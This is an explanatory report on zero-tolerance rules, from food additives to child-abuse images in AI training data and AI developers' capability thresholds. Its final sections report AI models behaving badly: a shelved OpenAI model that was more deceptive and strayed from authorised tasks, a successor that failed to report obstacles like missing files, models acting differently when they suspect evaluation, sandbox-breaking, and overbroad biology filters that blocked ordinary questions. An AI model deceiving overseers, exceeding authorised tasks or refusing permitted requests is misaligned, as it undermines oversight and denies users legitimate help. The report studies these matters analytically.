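Whether a rule saves lives on balance can depend on how much spending is assumed to cause one death. OSHA's arsenic and benzene standards would save lives on balance if that figure is $50 million, but would cause more deaths than they prevent if it is $15 million, even after adjusting Morrall's earlier numbers for inflation. The method also has deeper problems. Money that a factory spends on ventilation becomes income for whoever makes and installs the fans. Illness also makes people poor, so the link between income and health overstates how much losing income harms health. Viscusi's mechanism is plausible for a rule that costs billions, but it hardly applies to a ban on a lipstick dye that manufacturers can replace cheaply.

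Strict rules can do harm more directly through substitution, when users replace a banned product with a riskier one, and the evidence for this is better. The estimated 26% rise in risk from apple fungicides after a ban on benomyl does not depend on a theory about household budgets. Regulators can also check for riskier substitutes in advance.

The Delaney Clause may not have caused the best-known overreaction associated with it, the attempt to ban saccharin. The FDA also invoked its general safety rule. It estimated the cancer risk at between one and four in 10,000, at least a hundred times the one-in-a-million level it was beginning to treat as significant, so it would have proposed the ban even without the clause. Some consumer advocates suspected that the FDA had emphasised the clause to make it look ridiculous, though Merrill found nothing that confirmed this.

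Numerical limits can also produce overreactions, because agencies choose cautious assumptions when they estimate a risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, calculate that if an estimate multiplies five factors and the agency doubles each one to be safe, the result is 32 times too high. The exaggeration also varies from chemical to chemical, so an agency can control a small risk tightly while tolerating a larger one.

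### Radioactive shrimp as a control case

The FDA's response to Indonesian shrimp in August 2025 is a useful comparison because no zero-tolerance rule required it. US customs officers first detected caesium-137 in shipping containers. The FDA then sampled five of the firm's shrimp products and found caesium in one, a frozen breaded shrimp. *Radioactive Shrimp Recalled* gives the reading as 68.48 becquerels per kilogram, plus or minus 8.25, which is well above measurement error but far below the intervention level of 1,200.

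The FDA said this amount would not pose an acute hazard, according to CSPI. By the standard international conversion factor, an adult who ate a kilogram would receive about 0.9 microsieverts of radiation, roughly what an American gets from natural sources in two and a half hours.

The FDA still blocked the firm's shrimp and recommended a recall that included three lots of Walmart's own brand. It did not have to show that the shrimp exceeded 1,200 becquerels, because it acted on apparent insanitary conditions, as Shelby County Today's *FDA Advises Public Not to Eat, Sell, Serve Certain Imported Frozen Shrimp* reports. Two Indonesian authorities must now assure the FDA that shrimp and spices covered by the later certification rule are not contaminated with caesium-137, a standard that sounds much closer to zero than to 1,200 becquerels.

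So a regulator with a numerical limit can react to a small amount about as strongly as one without. If this was an overreaction, a zero-tolerance rule didn't cause it. Europe's border closures over chloramphenicol also may not have resulted from zero tolerance alone, because inspectors had found poor hygiene too. A single case can't show how often regulators would have acted just as strongly without a zero-tolerance rule.

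### The case for bright lines

A bright-line rule depends on one fact that is fairly easy to check. Its defenders care about what happens when companies, agencies and courts disagree, and the evidence on such disputes is more favorable to zero tolerance than most critics acknowledge.

Bright-line rules are easier to enforce than rules that depend on the size of a risk. When Public Citizen challenged the approval of the two dyes, it did not contest the FDA's risk estimates and gave up its right to a hearing on the evidence. It had to show only that the FDA had found that the dyes caused cancer and approved them anyway. Under a negligible-risk standard, it would have needed toxicologists to argue with a government panel about whether the risk was one in 9 million. The advantage is smaller when scientists still have to decide whether a substance causes cancer. Merrill lists questions that the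 clause leaves to the FDA, such as whether to count benign tumours or a positive result in only one sex of one species.

A ban also doesn't depend on estimates that nobody can check. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts tried just two values for each of three uncertain factors. The highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and the scientific evidence didn't establish which was best. If estimates for another chemical varied as widely and the highest were one in 1,000, the lowest would be one in 35 million, and the chemical would pass or fail a one-in-a-million test depending on who chose the assumptions. Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted better estimates and thought the Delaney Clause arbitrary, but someone who expects industry to influence the choice of assumptions can reasonably read their example as an argument for a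 ban.

Regulators can still face pressure under a bright-line rule. The FDA's late claim that the two dyes did not "induce cancer" reportedly came from the Justice Department, days before the government had to file its brief. The rule gave the lawyers no number to adjust, so they tried to change the finding. A reversal like that is much easier to notice than a small change to one assumption in a risk model.

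Strict rules can also lead companies to make cleaner products. In his 1978 article, Merrill reports that makers of PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, had found a way to reduce the leftover gas to undetectable levels. FDA staff were provisionally persuaded that none would then get into food. The Delaney Clause gave the companies a strong reason to do this, because they could lose the food-packaging market if any of the gas got into food. However, regulators were also tightening limits on vinyl chloride in factories.

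Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, objects on moral grounds to adding up costs and benefits across a population when some people profit from a risk and others suffer the injury. An individual may trade some safety for money, but a company making that trade for its customers is different. Keating also thinks that avoiding serious harm matters more than providing benefits, because death and disability take away people's basic ability to act. This is a serious reason to demand more safety than a cost-benefit calculation would recommend, but not to demand zero risk. The safety standard Keating defends requires only that no significant risk remain. His example is the 1996 law that replaced the Delaney Clause for pesticide residues.

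Defenders of zero-tolerance rules can also argue that people may fall ill while a regulator waits for a reliable estimate of the risk. Sunstein, who rejects the strong precautionary principle, acknowledges a collection of case studies in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos and DES.

### When each outcome is likely

Paralysis is most likely when one official finding triggers a ban, the agency decides when to make that finding, and a large industry or many consumers depend on the product. Vinyl chloride and saccharin both met these conditions. A company has the same incentive to avoid a finding if its own test can make its food unlawful and nobody else is likely to test it. Deadlines help, as does the right to petition an agency and sue if it doesn't answer. More staff would probably help as much as a looser standard.

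Agencies are more likely to evade a zero-tolerance rule when they think the harm is trivial and the law contains a word they can reinterpret. More sensitive tests add to the temptation because they find traces in more products, which the agency would then have to ban. An evasion can last for decades if no court rules on it, as the FDA's approval of methylene chloride in coffee has. Legislators can reduce the need for evasion by writing an exception for tiny risks into the law, but this creates disputes over risk estimates that a ban avoids.

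Overreaction depends less on the wording of the rule. It is more likely when people dread the hazard, when the cost falls on someone who can't vote in the regulating country, such as a foreign shrimp farmer, and when nobody has to estimate the risk of whatever replaces the restricted product. A numerical limit restrains a regulator only if the law provides no other grounds for acting.

Zero-tolerance rules work best where people can easily do without the substance, the alternatives are safer, and detecting a trace leads first to an investigation. Sudan I in chilli powder meets all three conditions, but fungicides on apples meet hardly any, since growers need some protection against disease and the substitutes may be worse.

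## Illegal images in AI training data

AI developers already face one zero-tolerance rule. In Britain, the United States and many other countries, it is a crime to possess or make even one sexual abuse image of a child. British law also applies to computer-made images. Mondaq's *AI‑Generated Indecent Images* explains that the ban on indecent photographs of children extends to "pseudo-photographs", images that look like photographs but are not, and that a separate offence covers cartoons and other drawn images.

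The usual defences depend on what people knew or why they had the images, not on how many they had. In England, people charged with possession can argue that they had not seen the image and had no reason to suspect what it was. This defence matters for AI because developers train models on billions of pictures that nobody has looked at.

### LAION-5B

Developers train image generators on pictures paired with captions. LAION, a German non-profit, published one of the largest collections, LAION-5B, which Stability AI helped pay for and used to train its image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that 3,226 entries in the collection were suspected of leading to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION (2023) put the size of the collection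 at more than 5.85 billion entries, so the suspected share was tiny.

| Count | Entries | Share of 5.85 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected by Stanford, 2023 | 3,226 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Confirmed, 2023 | 1,008 | 1 in 5.8 million |
| Removed by LAION, 2024 | 2,236 | 1 in 2.6 million |

The true number was probably higher. Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory checked only a subset of the files, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). The team identified illegal images by hashing, which gives each file a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of images already known to investigators. Unlike a chemical test, which can miss a very small amount, hash matching can find one known image among billions, but it misses any image that isn't on a list. British border officers have the same problem with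 their phone scanner, which finds known images in about 15 seconds but can't recognise a newly made one.

LAION's dataset contained only links, as LAION pointed out, but anyone training a model on it had to download the images and then possessed whatever was among them. Thiel told 404 Media that people who had downloaded the full dataset "absolutely" had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures. LAION had known this was possible. A researcher on its chat server was told there was "no guarantee all of them are out", according to a later 404 Media article.

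### What withdrawing the dataset could do

According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, LAION took the dataset offline immediately and asked users to delete their copies. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs. It had removed 2,236 links by checking the old version against lists from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them taken down. LAION described the new version as free of links to suspected material that the two organizations had gathered up to July 2024, which is a narrower claim than saying it was free of abuse images.

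The 2,236 links LAION removed included all 1,008 that outside organisations had confirmed for Stanford. The total is lower than Stanford's 3,226 suspected entries, presumably because LAION was matching against lists of material its partners already knew about. Many of the removed links had probably stopped working, according to The Decoder, so 2,236 may overstate how many known images a new user could still have downloaded. The figure also excludes unknown images.

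LAION stopped supplying the old list when it withdrew the dataset, but it could not recall existing copies. A copy whose images were downloaded in 2022 probably contains more illegal images than one downloaded in 2024, because child-protection groups had more of them taken down in between. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford asked anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned. People who kept their copies could compare them with the new release and delete what LAION had removed, but nobody could check whether they did.

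Cleaning the dataset did not change models that had already learned from it. Thiel praised LAION's work but wanted "tainted models" withdrawn too, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had called the most popular model for generating explicit imagery, stayed easily available until August 2024. The company Runway then removed it from a public site, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

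The possession ban is hard to apply to AI models. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that it contains a particular image. Britain responded by creating an offence that covers models and other tools "made or adapted" to create abuse images, with up to five years in prison. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet says that the offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. A general-purpose model is therefore outside the offence even if its training data included a few abuse images.

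### When a failed test is a crime

Testing whether an image generator can produce an abuse image may create one, so the test itself can break the law. Food laboratories don't have this problem because they look for a hazard that is either in the sample or not. English law allows a "legitimate reason" defence for possessing an abuse image but not for making one, and prompting a model to produce it would almost certainly count as making it. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says companies are legally blocked from this testing or face significant legal risk if they do it, and concludes that they can't tell when their safeguards fail.

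Developers can check some safeguards indirectly, such as by testing whether a filter rejects a written request before the model draws anything. These checks don't show what the model produces when a request gets past the filter. Even lawful tests would need to be large to rule out a low failure rate. By the rule of three, 300 attempts without a failure can't exclude a failure rate just under 1%. At that rate, offenders who made a million attempts would get nearly 10,000 images.

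A rule meant to eliminate abuse images also makes it harder to find out which models can generate them. Food companies may avoid testing for Listeria because a positive result is expensive, but they are allowed to test.

### Britain's plan to authorise testers

On November 12, 2025, the British government proposed amendments to a crime bill then before the House of Lords. Ministers would authorise particular organisations to test models, and those organisations would have a legal defence if a test produced illegal material. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. An expert group would help design safeguards to stop images leaking and to look after the testers.

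The bill already had a narrower testing power. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025). Two weeks later, he told the Lords that without a defence, testers could be prosecuted for images they created during testing (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

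Parliament passed the bill in April 2026. Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a minister may:

- attach conditions to an authorisation, and change, suspend or withdraw it;
- charge testers fees to cover the cost of running the scheme;
- create offences, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the conditions.

Parliament must approve the regulations that set up the scheme, but it doesn't vote on who gets an authorisation. The government wanted to be able to add or replace testers quickly.

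Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it only lets ministers make regulations. None had appeared by early December, so testers still seem to have no new defence more than a year after the announcement. The offence of making or possessing an image-generating tool was not in force in August 2026, although some press reports described it as already law.

The Act also permits testing without requiring it. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025) reports that the children's charity NSPCC wanted testing to be compulsory. Baroness Kidron, a member of the Lords who campaigns on children's safety online, proposed requiring every provider to assess the risk of its service being used to make abuse images. Under her amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* papers, a provider regulated under Britain's online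 safety law would have had two working days to tell the regulator about any risk it found. The new image-generator offence, as Parliament passed it, does not include this duty. Such a short deadline might have discouraged companies from looking for risks unless the law also required them to.

### The United States

Under United States federal law, someone charged with possessing fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroyed the images or reported them to the police, and showed them to nobody else. This helps a person who comes across an image by accident, but not a tester who intends to produce images and study them.

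Online companies must report apparent abuse material that they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but they have no general duty to search for it. A company that scans its training data therefore takes on legal duties it could avoid by not scanning.

American law on computer-made images is also less clear than Britain's. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that appear to show children, because making them need not involve a real child. Prosecutors can still bring charges over obscene images and over pictures altered to show an identifiable child. A tester can't know in advance which of these kinds of image a model will produce. At the end of 2025, federal law had no scheme like Britain's for authorising testers, and a British authorisation would not protect an American company that ran its tests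 in California.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Abuse images have been found in datasets other than LAION-5B. Researchers used NudeNet, a collection of over 700,000 pictures, to train software to recognise nudity. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found abuse images in the collection, including more than 120 of known victims. An app developer had uploaded NudeNet to Google's storage service without knowing that it contained such images. Google suspended his accounts, and he reported the dataset to the Canadian centre. Google could not easily ignore the images, but other developers may have concluded that it is safer not to check their datasets.

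Amazon searched its training data and reported what it found. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the US clearing house had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon. The company had set its scanner to flag too much rather than too little, and expected many false positives. It did not give details of where the material came from, which left investigators with little to act on.

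False alarms are hard to avoid when screening for something very rare. Suppose a scanner that looks for unknown abuse images wrongly flags one innocent picture in 10,000. In a collection the size of LAION-5B, it would raise about 585,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 3,226 suspected images and every one was illegal, only about one flag in 180 would be right. A developer can delete everything flagged and lose 0.01% of its data, but police can't investigate that many images. A scanner that is good enough for cleaning a dataset may therefore be useless for finding victims.

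Counts of what models produce also need careful interpretation. The British government announced in November 2025 that reports of AI-generated abuse material had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report covers a web page, which may contain one image or hundreds. The number of images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560, but the share in the most severe legal category rose from 41% to 56%.

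Later figures make the trend clearer. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before. IWF (2026) then reported finding more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and just over 4,500. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but probably not most of the increase in videos.

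In early 2026 Ofcom, the European Commission and Britain's data-protection regulator opened investigations after people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's online safety law, could investigate because Grok was part of a social network. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) explains that a standalone chatbot might have been outside Ofcom's powers. The government promised to close this gap. The data-protection case was still open in October, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026).

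In November 2026 Ofcom announced stronger rules for online services. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that more services will have to match uploads against known images, and some will have to use automated tools to look for unknown ones. If Parliament approves them, the rules should take effect in early 2027. Companies that break them could be fined up to 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). The rules concern what users generate, upload and share, so they don't replace tests of a model before its release.

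### Is zero the right limit?

The case for zero tolerance is stronger here than for any of the food hazards. A photograph of abuse records a crime against a real child, and each new viewer adds to the harm. This harm does not have to be extrapolated from animal tests. The images also have no legitimate use in a training set, so LAION lost nothing of value by deleting 2,236 links out of 5.85 billion. A permitted level of one in a million would have let the whole dataset pass, even by Stanford's higher count, and the images would have been just as harmful to the children in them.

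The argument is less direct for wholly synthetic images, because they may not show a real child. The British government argues that many of these images show the likeness of real children, that offenders use them for grooming and blackmail, and that large numbers of synthetic images may make it harder to identify real victims. The last point alone is a good reason not to exempt images that someone claims are synthetic, since investigators would have to disprove the claim every time.

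The ban hasn't caused an obvious overreaction. The LAION-5B dataset was unavailable for about eight months, which inconvenienced researchers, but the alternative was to keep distributing links to abuse images. There is stronger evidence that the ban has caused paralysis, because the British government, which supports it, acknowledged that it was stopping companies from testing their safeguards. It's harder to say how many abuse images have resulted from this lack of testing, because some companies might not have tested anyway and offenders can retrain a model after its release.

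An exception for small numbers of images would not fix this, since a thorough test of a weak model could produce hundreds. Britain's approach is better because it keeps the limit at zero for everyone except named testers, who must follow rules about what they make and keep. But an authorised tester could leak images, and a slow or expensive approval process could leave small developers without a lawful way to test. These risks are reasons to set strict conditions and publish how long approvals take, though the government must first set up the scheme.

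## How AI developers treat early signs of dangerous capabilities

For most dangerous capabilities, AI developers set their own limits. They publish frameworks that name capability thresholds and describe the safeguards they will add when a model reaches one. New laws require some of these frameworks. Since 2025, several models have come close to a threshold without clearly crossing it, and developers have usually added safeguards and released them.

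### From threat model to decision

The developer Anthropic described its tests for biological weapons in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's testing that it published in May 2025. They have five stages:

1. Anthropic writes a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. For its lower weapons threshold, the worry is that a model would significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it.
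2. Testers turn parts of that account into tasks. These include questions about virology, computer work that the model does alone, and planning exercises for human volunteers.
3. Where they can, they use a version of the model without its trained refusals and give it search and research tools. This shows what the model can do, whether or not the public version would do it.
4. They compare the score with a line set in advance, or with the scores of people who didn't have the model. The improvement over those people is the model's "uplift".
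5. The company weighs all the results and decides which safeguards the model needs.

Most of the tests can only rule a danger out. A model that fails basic virology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus, but one that answers them correctly may still be useless in a laboratory. Showing that a model is dangerous takes harder tests, usually with human participants. If a model passes the easy tests before anyone has finished the hard ones, its developer can't show either that it is safe or that it is dangerous.

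A weak positive of this kind resembles a trace finding because both occur where the test method is least reliable. But a chemist can usually recheck a doubtful reading by running a better test on the same sample. Anthropic (2026) supported a long laboratory trial to settle its doubts about a model's abilities in biology, and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A model's measured ability can also rise after its release, when users find better prompts or connect it to better tools.

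### The trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk.

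| Group | Average score | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had an uplift of 1.53 times in an earlier round of testing.

Opus 4 was below the 2.8 line, so Anthropic could have called the risk acceptable, but it decided the result was too close to the line to rule the danger out. The small groups justify some caution. If we take the ranges in the table at face value, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to 6.3 (76 ÷ 12).

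No model could have reached the 5-times line, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would score only four times that. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to meet if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore have cleared a model, but it couldn't have shown that one was over the upper line.

Other evidence was mixed. Biosecurity specialists who questioned Opus 4 over three days thought it substantially increased the risk at certain steps towards a weapon, but it did poorly at other important steps. Every participant in the planning trial made at least one critical error, and a written plan is a long way from a weapon. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a small laboratory study from 2024 in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures,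 and those with Claude did no better than those without it. However, the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which suggests that practical skill may be less of a barrier than many experts had thought.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required them for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not shown to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

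The main new protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of weapons-related material. Anthropic also strengthened its defences against theft of the model. For example, it limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a file as large as the model. These safeguards reduce misuse but do not end it, because people keep finding ways around them.

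### OpenAI's precautions

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability and turned on the safeguards required at that level, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

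OpenAI's framework has two main levels. Its safeguards against misuse include resistance to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), monitoring for harmful use, and limiting some access to vetted users, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). At the "Critical" level, OpenAI commits to halting further development.

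The two companies reached similar decisions from different evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July of that year and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. The list alone isn't evidence that the other six avoided trials for fear of the results, because these trials are also slow and expensive.

### Is "cannot rule out" a zero-tolerance trigger?

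A developer that must act unless it can rule out a danger has accepted a burden of proof like the one in a zero-risk standard. Nobody can prove that a model would never help a terrorist, so a strict version of this rule would require action on every capable model.

Claude Sonnet 4 raised the average score from 25% to 42%, and Anthropic released it with ordinary protections. Under a zero-tolerance rule, any confirmed uplift would have been a violation, but Anthropic's threshold was significant help. Its 2.8 cutoff worked more like an action level, with a safety margin for uncertain results.

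The consequence was also much milder than the Delaney Clause's ban, because Opus 4 went on sale with a filter. A decision-maker needs to be more certain of a risk to justify a more expensive response. Suppose that misuse of a model would cause $100 billion of harm. Safeguards would cost $50 million and prevent half of the expected harm, while a ban would cost $10 billion and prevent all of it. The safeguards are worth their cost if the chance of misuse is above 0.1%, since at 0.1% the expected harm is $100 million and they would prevent $50 million of it. The ban is worth its cost only if the chance is above 10%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why "we can't rule it out" may justify a filter without justifying a ban.

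A company also has less reason to delay a decision when the consequence is mild than the EPA had over vinyl chloride. Anthropic could publish a borderline result knowing it could still sell the model. The risk is that a company will respond to every finding by adding filters, even when the finding calls for withholding the model.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came close to a ban. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied to Opus 4, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". But Stelling and colleagues point out that there was already an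 exception, since Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and gave up the general commitment to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. It had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and an uncertain result made a weak case.
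- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and economic growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later levels would need. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, says that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to delaying a model in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The other is when all its competitors at that level can make such an argument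 and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

Anthropic must also publish a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If a decision depends largely on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

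Anthropic considered keeping the old policy in name by defining the higher levels of safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Changing the rule openly was better than evading it. But Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to make the change, whereas Arthur Flemming had promised to go to Congress if he wanted the cancer clause loosened.

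The argument about competitors is plausible, since a pause by one company would not stop the others. But every developer can make that argument at once, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the rewrite by someone who had helped to shape the original, argues that people should judge changes on their merits, and that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons but not hard to change policies in general. That is fair to a company that learns from experience, but it doesn't help outsiders who relied on the promise to pause, because such a promise is valuable mainly when keeping it has become inconvenient.

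### The next threshold

Anthropic now considers its lower weapons threshold met. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It is less certain about a higher threshold, CB-2, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic decided that an earlier model, Mythos 5, fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

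That description would have been close to the higher threshold of 2025, which covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The current wording, adopted on May 26, 2026, requires that a model be able to replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic said the revision better matched the threat it had in mind. The timing doesn't show evasion, because the change came before the Mythos 5 card and outsiders can't know what early results the company had by then. Anthropic also had little to gain from avoiding the finding, since crossing CB-2 would commit it to extending its existing protections to more uses and sharing policy advice, not to withdrawing the model.

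The latest test results leave the same uncertainty. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the November 2026 system card on a trial in which teams worked on two scenarios. In one, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but asked what higher number would have counted.

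Anthropic should be able to answer that question. In 2025 it at least published the figures 2.8 and 5, so readers could see that Opus 4 had passed and that Anthropic had added safeguards anyway. Its current policy relies on an overall argument about risk, which can include more evidence but is harder to check. An outside *Review of the CB risk determination* for Mythos 5.1 urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, expand its trials with people, and commission independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, the newest automated test for the CB-2 threshold dated from May.

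Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use Mythos. When Fable blocks a biology request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

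NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that Anthropic had accepted broad restrictions on Fable 5 because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules, and in testing the number of biology requests passed to another model fell by about 85%. Many of the redirected requests had been ordinary questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that Fable 5 still refused work on virology and toxicology. In November, Fable 5.2 cut biology blocks by about 40% compared with Fable 5.1. The original filter was probably an overreaction, at least for people asking about their own test results, but Anthropic could correct it without new legislation. However, the public has to take the company's word that the looser filter is as robust as the old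 one.

### Withholding a model and filtering its training data

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

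The problem was the model's own conduct, and a filter for dangerous user requests would do little about that. But OpenAI wasn't requiring perfect behaviour. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later and acknowledged in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two tests the new model failed to mention obstacles to its work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. The episode is good evidence that a company will sometimes act on a bad result from its own tests, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if it had no replacement ready within weeks.

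Unlike a food sample, a model may respond to signs that it is being tested, which also weakens alignment tests. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to keep a dangerous capability out of its model from the start. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), gives the effect on one hacking test:

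| Model | Score on the hacking test |
| --- | --- |
| Previous Kimi model | 33% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The removal reduced the new model's gain by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48. Most of the remaining gain probably came from general programming skill, since someone who can find a flaw to repair it can often exploit it too. Deleting a link to an illegal image removed that link from LAION's dataset, but a model can still hack well after its developer deletes every document about hacking.

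Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on November 4. Anyone can now run the model without Moonshot's supervision or train it on the missing material. Removing that material may still have been worthwhile, because it raised the failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%, but it did not come close to eliminating the capability.

### How much risk developers accept

The public cannot learn from any of these decisions how much risk a developer is willing to impose. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining the maximum risk they would accept.

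| Developer | Score for defining acceptable risk | What its framework offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 22% | A list of outcomes to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud |
| OpenAI | 16% | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack |
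| Google DeepMind | under 10% | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined |

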